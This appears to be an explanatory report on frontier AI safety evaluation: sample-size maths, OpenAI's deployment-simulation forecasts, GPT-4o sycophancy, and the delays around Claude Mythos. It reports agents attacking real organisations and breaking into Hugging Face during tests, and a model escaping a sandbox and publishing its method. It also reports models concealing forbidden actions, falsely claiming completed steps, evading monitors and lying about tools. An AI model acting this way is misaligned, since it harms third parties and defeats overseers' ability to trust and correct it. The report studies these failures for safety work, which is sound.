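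Larger projects cost much more. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, surveyed tests in which agents work on long, realistic projects. In one, Anthropic's agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer, for about $20,000. Running it ten times would cost about $200,000, so evaluators usually run such tests once. Costs in the survey ranged from less than $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was. Kapoor and colleagues' own test, in which an agent developed an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check whether Apple had finished its review.

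Skilled work on an agent can reduce the computing an evaluation needs. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold and instructions for one of its hacking agents, using separate practice tasks, and the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same token limit. Its best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A tester with three days would not have time for this work and might need nearly eight times as many tokens to get the same result.

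Evaluators can also save tokens by making fewer attempts, for example with AISI's stopping tool, which is based on a method from Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*. Arviv (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, reports using 80% less computing on a public leaderboard in return for accepting an uncertainty interval 2.5 points wide. Hugging Face describes a larger saving on another collection of benchmarks, where a hundredth or less of the computing gave almost the same ranking of models.

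An evaluator could use the tokens saved for longer attempts, since 500 attempts of 2.5 million tokens use as many tokens as 100 attempts of 12.5 million. But these methods keep an average or a ranking accurate, so cutting repeat attempts is safer on tasks the model always solves than on tasks it has almost never solved.

More attempts also produce more transcripts to read. In one case study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its automated tests, looking for refusals, faulty tools and similar problems. Many transcripts from such tests are dozens of pages long. At five minutes each, one person would need about 67 working days to read them all, so AISI has developed software to help. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the record of a long project can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, and a reviewer may miss something important in it even with automated analysis.

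### What testers can do before they get the model

By 2024, AISI was writing a plan for each test before access began, a practice it calls preregistration. The plan covered the risk, the scoring method, the analysis and the kind of headline claims AISI expected to make. AISI's research directors and outside advisers could criticise the plan while there was still time to change it.

The later results on compute suggest adding token budgets and a stopping rule to that plan. An evaluator who decides in advance how flat a curve must be before testing stops will be less tempted to call it flat because a deadline is near. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same token budgets, over a wide range of budgets. AISI already ran its automated tests periodically on public models as a baseline for new ones. It can do the long, expensive runs on those older models before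 access to a new model begins, then use the access period for work that requires the new model.

Tests that give partial credit are also worth preparing. AISI advises breaking hard tasks into steps so that a score can show how close a model is to a dangerous ability. The Last Ones has 32 steps. Completing 25 is a much clearer warning than completing three, but a pass-or-fail test would record both as failures.

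### Risks nobody tested for

These figures apply only to dangers that the testers were looking for. The discovery formula depends on the rate at which testers find a problem, and that rate is close to zero if nobody is searching for it, however long the evaluation lasts. Testers can't judge the risk of manipulation from a curve that levels off on hacking tasks, or the risk of fraud from seven hours of resistance to biological requests.

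In 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation that it describes as routine, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The evaluation was meant to measure skill, and a success rate would not have recorded whom the agents attacked. AISI later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain. AISI began simulating such attacks only after real ones had occurred, and it used the simulations to test GPT-6 Astra.

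AISI's careful preregistration can only cover risks that somebody has thought of. More imaginative planning would help, but the methods for it are weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on the tools and systems around them. It also says that most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their models.

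Open-ended projects offer some chance of finding the others, provided people read what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues read the records of their iPhone app project and found that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review. The app was still published, so a test that checked only the outcome would have recorded a success.

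## OpenAI's deployment simulation: how many samples catch a rare behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because of a behaviour it had no test for. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday OpenAI began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about a day.

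The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their ratings and usage.

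The new version did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, as this kind of flattery is usually called. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the automated and A/B test results, relied on the results, and later called this "the wrong call".

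A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same result with more precision. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies, and then judged it partly by the same kind of ratings. Checking each reply for flattery might have revealed the change within a few hundred conversations, since some testers had sensed a problem just by talking to the model. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative.

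### From a rate to a number of samples

Testers may notice a common behaviour by chatting, but to find a rare one they have to plan the number of samples. If a model shows a behaviour in a fraction p of its replies, the chance that it doesn't appear in any of n independent replies is:

(1 − p)^n

The tester has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when this falls to 5%, which happens at:

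n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works for small p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Catching a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 replies therefore takes about 30,000 samples.

| Rate of the behaviour | Samples for a 50% chance of seeing it | Samples for 95% | Samples for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
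| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million |

Catching a behaviour that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many samples, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

A tester who sees no instance of a behaviour in n samples can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies this rule to a sample of 100,000 conversations, which gives a limit of roughly 0.003%. The 20,000 clean runs in Apollo's second test of GPT-6 Astra rule out rates above 0.015% under the instructions Apollo used.

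METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was mainly about the model's time horizon, included a much smaller test of this kind. METR ran three invented scenarios ten times each, giving the model a chance to blackmail someone, leak information or leave a trapped executive to die. The model never took the harmful action. Together, the 30 clean runs rule out only average rates above roughly 10%, and the ten clean runs of any one scenario rule out only rates above 26%. If the model blackmailed someone in one run out of five, METR would still have an 11% chance of seeing no blackmail in ten runs.

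METR called its sample very limited and drew no confident conclusions from it. But it read the model's reasoning in all 30 runs, which gave it more information than the count of zero. In one run, the model considered that the executive's incapacity might prevent its own deletion, then decided against doing harm. A tester who counted only actions would have recorded that run the same way as one where the idea never came up.

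### Samples that depend on one another

The formula applies only if the samples are independent, and often they aren't. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios. If the scenario alone determined what the model did, the repeats added no information, and METR effectively had only three samples rather than 30. Three samples without the behaviour rule out only rates above 63%.

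Dependence is usually partial. If a tester collects m replies to each prompt, the standard correction for the effective number of samples is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between replies to the same prompt, which is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if it determines the result. Suppose a tester collects 30,000 replies by sampling 100 from each of 300 prompts. Even if ρ is only 0.1, these are equivalent to about 2,750 independent replies, so seeing no cases of the behaviour rules out rates above 0.11%, compared with 0.01% for 30,000 independent replies. A tester who can collect 30,000 replies and wants to know how a model behaves in general should usually use 30,000 different prompts.

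More samples also can't correct for evaluation awareness, which may affect every sample. Handwritten prompts are especially easy for a model to recognise as tests, and they cover only the situations their writers thought of.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI reuses its customers' conversations to get a large number of varied and realistic prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

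OpenAI first takes recent conversations with its current model and uses software to remove account details and other identifying information. It then picks user messages at random and deletes everything that came after them in each conversation. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. For example, if someone asked GPT-5.2 for a cover letter and then asked it to make the letter sound more confident, GPT-5.4 would get the conversation up to and including the second request and write its own reply.

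Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track. OpenAI adds any new kinds to its list and finalises the instructions for the AI model that grades the replies. It then counts how often each kind occurs and uses these counts as its forecasts. If OpenAI releases the model being tested, it runs the same grader on real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

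Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's reasoning models, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use of the business version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding product and its API. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to invented web search results.

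For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, along with the statistical tests it would use. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI couldn't have used these final forecasts to decide whether to release GPT-5.4, because the model was already out.

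### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Behaviour | Measured with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured with GPT-5.4 | Error (factor) |
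|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation came within 5% of the actual rate of lying about tools, even though that rate had more than tripled. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. OpenAI would have expected this behaviour to almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

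More samples wouldn't have fixed that error. The GPT-5.2 sample had 200,000 conversations, in which a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would produce about 70 cases. The forecast corresponds to only three or four, a difference too large to be due to chance. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what the model had originally done. They concluded that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated product and the real one. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

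The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods gave a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. The difficult prompts can miss a change because they are too few or too familiar. For example, none of the four models failed any of the difficult prompts on extremism, but the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

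The simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, which takes no effort. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome, which gives most weight to errors about common behaviours. The result depended heavily on one behaviour, fabricating facts. The registered data mistakenly listed GPT-5.2's rate for this behaviour as 74. When the team corrected it to 267.7, the average comparison changed from slightly favouring the simulation to slightly favouring the assumption of no change. Neither difference was statistically significant.

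Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation forecast eight more accurately than an assumption of no change did. Developers most want to know about these behaviours, but the comparison favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected for having changed. Developers also can't know before a release which behaviours will change this much. It seems sensible to treat a forecast of a large change as a reason to investigate, but not to treat a forecast of no change as proof that the rate will stay the same.

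OpenAI's team drew its conversations from a long period, but now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between that model and the next, perhaps because OpenAI kept adjusting its instructions to the model.

### Finding behaviours that nobody listed

The automated audit is the part of the method that might have helped with GPT-4o. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model and nobody had been looking for. OpenAI knows of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from this period. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. These results are encouraging, but they are little evidence about what the audit would miss, because its one success came after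 the fact and involved a fairly common behaviour.

Discovering an unknown behaviour also takes more samples than the 3/p rule suggests, because an auditor who sees something odd once may not recognise it as a pattern. The team assumed that its audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour if the sample contained at least ten cases. It also wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. With 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate that meets this target is 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average. Under these assumptions, discovering an unknown behaviour therefore takes about 20/p samples, nearly seven times as many as seeing a known one once.

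The method might well have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, but only if flattery had counted as a problem in the audit. The A/B test also used real conversations, which are more realistic than any simulation, and OpenAI still misread them. None of the 20 behaviours in the study is plain flattery. The closest are reinforcing delusional beliefs and encouraging emotional reliance, and the forecast for emotional reliance was a third of the real rate.

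Models rarely recognise the simulated conversations as artificial, which is a clear improvement on handwritten tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests.

### Extending the method to agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may take hundreds of actions, such as opening files or running programs, and each result depends on the state of other systems at that moment. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to find out whether it would damage them, so in the simulation a second model invents the results of the agent's actions.

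OpenAI tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks that its own employees had given to agents. To make the invented results realistic, it gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past actions and their results, and read-only access to network services. A third model was then shown a real record and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them. The third model was based on GPT-5.4, however, and a more capable model under test might notice differences that it missed.

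Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to estimate how the model would behave as a coding agent inside the company. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways, such as treating existing work as its own or making changes when the user had only asked a question. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and the monitor recorded no case at level 4. If the sample was about 120,000 tasks, as in the paper, that rules out level-4 rates above one in 40,000, which still leaves room for up to 25 such cases in a million tasks.

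That calculation assumes the monitor would recognise a level-4 case. OpenAI tested its monitor on unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing the description of a known category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the level-3 cases as 3, although it rated 95% of them as at least 2. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so if the monitor gives those ratings to only half of the cases of a new problem, reviewers need 6/p samples instead of 3/p for the same chance of seeing one.

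In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra got roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had found more likely to attempt things its users hadn't asked for. The reliability of this comparison depends on the number of flags. At a rate of 0.01%, 54,000 tasks would produce about five flags, and chance could easily explain a drop from five to two or three, but it is very unlikely to explain a drop from 200 to 100.

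### What old conversations can't show

Old conversations can't include uses that only a new model makes possible. When OpenAI launched its long-running "dots" agents in September 2026, it had few earlier conversations that resembled their work. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would still work after a large jump in what a model can do. Evaluators also can't learn much from a sample of ordinary users about what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, so the method doesn't replace tests of dangerous capabilities or safeguards.

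OpenAI says its experiments also couldn't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Yet if a service handled a billion conversations a day, that failure would happen about 100 times daily.

Testers can find some rare failures with fewer samples by choosing which conversations to sample. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and testers know it occurs only in the 1% that are about a personal crisis, they can sample only from those. The failure occurs once in 100,000 of them, so the testers need about 300,000 conversations instead of 30 million. They then multiply the rate they find by 1% to get the overall rate. OpenAI's LASER tool uses classifiers and reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. But this kind of selection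 helps only if testers have a good idea of where the failure occurs.

A related method changes the model instead of the prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful replies more often, and then correct for the change mathematically. In the simplest case, if the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to produce a particular harmful reply, each such reply counts as a thousandth of a case. This greatly reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often one prompt leads to harm, but it doesn't identify which of a billion prompts to try.

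The method also regenerates only a single reply. In a real conversation, the user would react to that reply and the new model would respond, so the exchange might move further from the original with each turn. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but that was a preliminary result about average rates. It doesn't show what happens when flattery gradually strengthens a delusion over a week of conversations, or when an agent works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

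### What outsiders can do without private data

An outside evaluator can't check the developer's forecasts without the conversations, which only the developer has. A company about to launch its first chatbot has no conversations to replay, and a company with 10,000 could at best rule out rates above 0.03%.

Sheahan and Carroll tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to earlier OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with its recent models. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than guessing.

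The errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that the average error on misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, but the grader got much worse at noticing when a model hid its uncertainty.

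A smaller sample may be enough to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts each, and ranked them by how often a grader found any problem. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Behaviour in ordinary conversations may therefore help predict how a model would behave when more is at stake. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both scores might mostly reflect common faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty, in which case neither ranking would be much use for judging rare and serious ones.

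### Buying samples instead of days

Independent samples can all run at the same time, so a developer with enough computing power can finish in hours what would take weeks if the conversations ran one after another. If each conversation takes 2,000 tokens to read and answer, 100,000 of them take 200 million tokens. An outside evaluator whose connection handles two million tokens an hour would need 100 hours, or about four days. With ten times the capacity, the evaluator would need ten hours. A faster connection can therefore help more than a longer access window when measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

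This doesn't work for a single long task, such as Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser, where each step depends on the one before. Computing power also can't replace the time people need to think of new questions, such as whether a model flatters its users.

Grading adds to the cost. If OpenAI graded each of the 20 behaviours separately, its 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 required 14 million judgements by a reasoning model. A developer can build and check the graders between releases, and OpenAI describes the infrastructure as a one-time cost. The developer can then widen coverage by paying for more computing, whereas widening a conventional test suite takes more people to write more tests.

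People still have to look at some of the results. The rates for GPT-5.4 add up to about 1.4% of replies, or roughly 10,000 flags in 700,000 conversations. At five minutes per flag, one person would need about 105 working days to read them all. Reading only 100 from each of the 20 categories would take one person about 21 working days, or ten people about two.

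## Claude Mythos: months of delay before public release

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public first got a model of that class on 9 June, 105 days later. No outside test of Anthropic's models took nearly that long. But Anthropic spent much of that time on things other than testing, and it found the model's most worrying behaviour only after staff had started using it.

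### From first use to public release

Anthropic had normally let staff use a new snapshot as soon as the tests it ran during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic limited the first deployable version to a small group for 24 hours. During that time, specialists in alignment, security and the model's internals ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They checked whether the model was hiding abilities and whether it would steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. Research leaders reviewed the findings before they opened the model to the rest of the staff.

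The specialists found no coherent harmful goals in the model, and it refused to help steal its weights. But it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't, and it was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor.

Over the next weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, researchers told the model to escape from a closed environment and report back. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped similar evaluations for every user. In rare cases, early versions did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and tried to conceal it. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. It says it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them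 to staff.

A longer review might have caught some of this. Anthropic says the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. But the automated tests were also poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour appeared, and a small group of testers couldn't match the variety of work that staff gave the model. Some of the behaviour was also rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, so a tester would need more than three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one. An extra week would have given testers more transcripts, but would have done less to make the tests realistic.

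On 7 April, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview and offered the model to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The alignment assessment alone took "many hundreds of hours of expert time", which would be 100 person-days if it means 800 hours. Anthropic delayed public release mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and it wanted defenders to have the model first. The company's policy on catastrophic risks did not require the delay. Unfinished testing doesn't seem to have been the cause either, since Anthropic says it assessed alignment to the standard it uses for a full public release.

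| Period in 2026 | Days | Who could use the newest model | Main purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 February | 1 | A small testing group | Testing | No coherent harmful goals found, but the worst behaviour missed |
| 24 February to 7 April | 42 | Staff and some outside pilot users | Use and testing | A few dozen incidents, and changes to training |
| 7 April to 9 June | 63 | Selected partners as well | Head start for defenders, and work on safeguards | A version with safeguards for the public |
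| 9 to 12 June | 3 | The public, with safeguards | General use | A reported way around the safeguards |
| 12 June to 1 July | 19 | No customers for most of the period | Waiting for permission | Commitments to the US government |

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, it released a newer model in two forms, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but its safeguards detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it scored about the same as Opus 4.8 in hacking tests. The public waited 105 days for the model's other abilities, and on 9 June only partners still had access to its full hacking ability.

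### The government's suspension of Fable 5

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

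The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

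In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If they spent 2,000 hours (250 person-days) and the chance of success was the same in every hour, the result implies a median search time of more than about 460 hours, compared with the seven hours AISI needed for an earlier system's biology safeguards. This estimate is probably too high, because testers repeat one another's failed attempts. It was still a strong result against universal jailbreaks, but it left open whether narrower ones existed.

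During the 19 days, Anthropic promised the government that it would search for security problems and deal with them, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). It also added safeguards against the reported weakness. That work may have taken part of the 19 days, but the two sides spent weeks negotiating, so Anthropic probably spent most of the period waiting for permission.

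### Why testing before public release can come too late

A developer that delays a model's release usually keeps using the model internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that three dangers remain: thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist, employees can misuse the model, and the model can pursue goals its developers didn't intend, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. METR compares AI with dangerous pathogens, which researchers have to secure long before anyone makes a product from them.

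METR still thinks tests before public release are necessary, because they can prevent misuse by customers. But it also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. Thirteen months later, Anthropic held a model back from its staff for such a review for the first time, but only for a day.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), a blog post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further and argues that delaying only a model's public release may do harm. If a company lets a model with harmful goals do most of the work of building its successor, the successor may inherit those goals. By the time the company tests the successor for public release, people may already depend on it, and it may be able to deceive its testers or influence the release decision. On this view, the best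 time to intervene would have been before the company gave the first model that work.

Delay also widens the gap between the AI a company has and the AI everyone else knows about. Outside researchers can't study the model, governments and businesses have less time to prepare, and a few people control abilities that nobody else has. The post acknowledges that giving selected partners access provides some of the benefits of a public release, but argues that most are lost. It recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. Its author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

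In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes to prevent gaps between internal and public models by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. He estimates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's own capability index. Counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable raises the estimate to 5.4 points. The rule would stop a company from using a dangerous model for research while withholding it from the public, but it would also give the company a new reason to release the model early.

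### The case for holding Mythos back

The argument against delay is weakest when a model's main danger is misuse by the public. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have let anyone with a credit card attack essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's staff could have misused the model too, but there were far fewer of them and the company could monitor their work. Delaying the release kept many more people from adding to the risks METR describes, though it did not remove those risks.

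A head start also lets defenders repair flaws before attackers know about them. Its value depends on how many repairs they finish, so a 63-day delay helps much less if the partners find thousands of flaws and software maintainers can fix only a few each week. A developer could decide when to release based on the number of serious flaws still unrepaired, which would be a better guide than a fixed date.

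The AI Futures post concedes that delay reduces misuse in the near term, but considers its effect on misuse unclear in the medium term and probably bad in the long term, since a later release would bring a larger jump in what the public can do. It also acknowledges that an early release helps rival developers, who can use the model in their own research or train their models on its answers, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing early.

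Near-term effects deserved the most weight in the Mythos case because the flaws already existed and the model could find them. Fable 5 also shows that developers have options between fully releasing a model and withholding it. The public got most of the model's abilities, while only partners had access to the dangerous ones. This reduced the secrecy that worries AI Futures without giving attackers the same tools. The approach works only when the developer can separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and it doesn't protect against a model that has harmful goals of its own.

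### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for safety broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own, before any of the models had been publicly released. Hugging Face was not part of the test, so withholding the models from the public did not protect it.

The breach strongly supports METR's claim that a model can do harm before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, drew the same conclusion in a post that Axios quotes: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He wants outsiders to test models during training.

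The breach also shows a limit of METR's advice to test earlier, because the test itself gave the models their opportunity. More days of testing under the same conditions would have given them more opportunities. Better isolation and monitoring might have helped, and a developer has to have those in place before the first run. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that such measures help but can't be relied on against a system much smarter than the people who build them.

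There is less evidence for AI Futures' stronger claim. The breach shows that withholding a model from the public can leave outsiders exposed, but not that an earlier release would have made them safer.

### A fixed wait before internal use

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a legal minimum period of safety testing before internal use. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and could rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together. Until the wait ends, the developer could use the model only for safety testing.

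The waiting period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. The auditor can later use it to confirm that the model in use is the one the developer registered. Training can continue during the wait. Suppose the wait is 10 days and a developer registers checkpoints on 1, 6 and 11 March. They become available for general use inside the company on 11, 16 and 21 March. After the first wait, staff always have a fairly recent model.

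annawang considered stopping the training of the next checkpoint as well, but rejected the idea. It would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in training methods would accumulate during the wait and produce a larger jump afterwards.

The exact hash also gives the developer a reason to leave faults unfixed. If the developer finds a fault on day nine of a 10-day wait and retrains the model to fix it, the weights change and the repaired version needs a new wait. The developer can use the faulty version the next day or the repaired one in 10 days. With a 90-day wait, the developer would be considerably more tempted to leave a moderate fault alone. The wait could instead start with any earlier checkpoint similar enough to the final one, an option annawang mentions, but then someone would have to judge the similarity.

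The rule covers a family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait. Models below a fixed level of capability are exempt. The comparison is well designed because a developer can't avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose "substantially" means five points on some index, and the last model to complete a wait scored 100. A model that scores 103 isn't covered, but the next one, at 106, is, even though it gained only three points. The developer is the first to judge whether its model is covered, so it has a reason to underestimate the model's capability. annawang would penalise developers that get this wrong, but doesn't specify the penalty.

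In an emergency, such as a harmful model causing damage that a newly trained one could stop, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to that incident. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission. These limits make it hard to use the exception routinely, although a developer that wants its newest model early would still have an incentive to call a problem an emergency.

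The larger weakness is that the rule counts calendar days. A developer could register 100 checkpoints, test three and let the days add up for the rest. It could also describe ordinary programming as a safety test. The auditor would need to see what the developer tested and how, which a hash doesn't reveal.

If Anthropic had registered the first version of Mythos Preview on 23 February, staff would have had to wait until 5 March to use it under a 10-day rule, or until 24 May under a 90-day rule. Anthropic could have used the extra time to run many more simulated sessions and retry tests that had failed. But it learned about the worst behaviour from the kind of varied internal use that the rule would have delayed. A wait would have been most useful if Anthropic had spent it giving the model realistic work on isolated computers, where a reckless action couldn't damage anything important.

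### Anthropic's 14 days and OpenAI's reviews

On 30 November, Anthropic adopted a narrower wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this promise from an essay by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The promise doesn't rule out other internal work, so a model could still delete files or leak information on its first day. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, with a government agency able to extend it.

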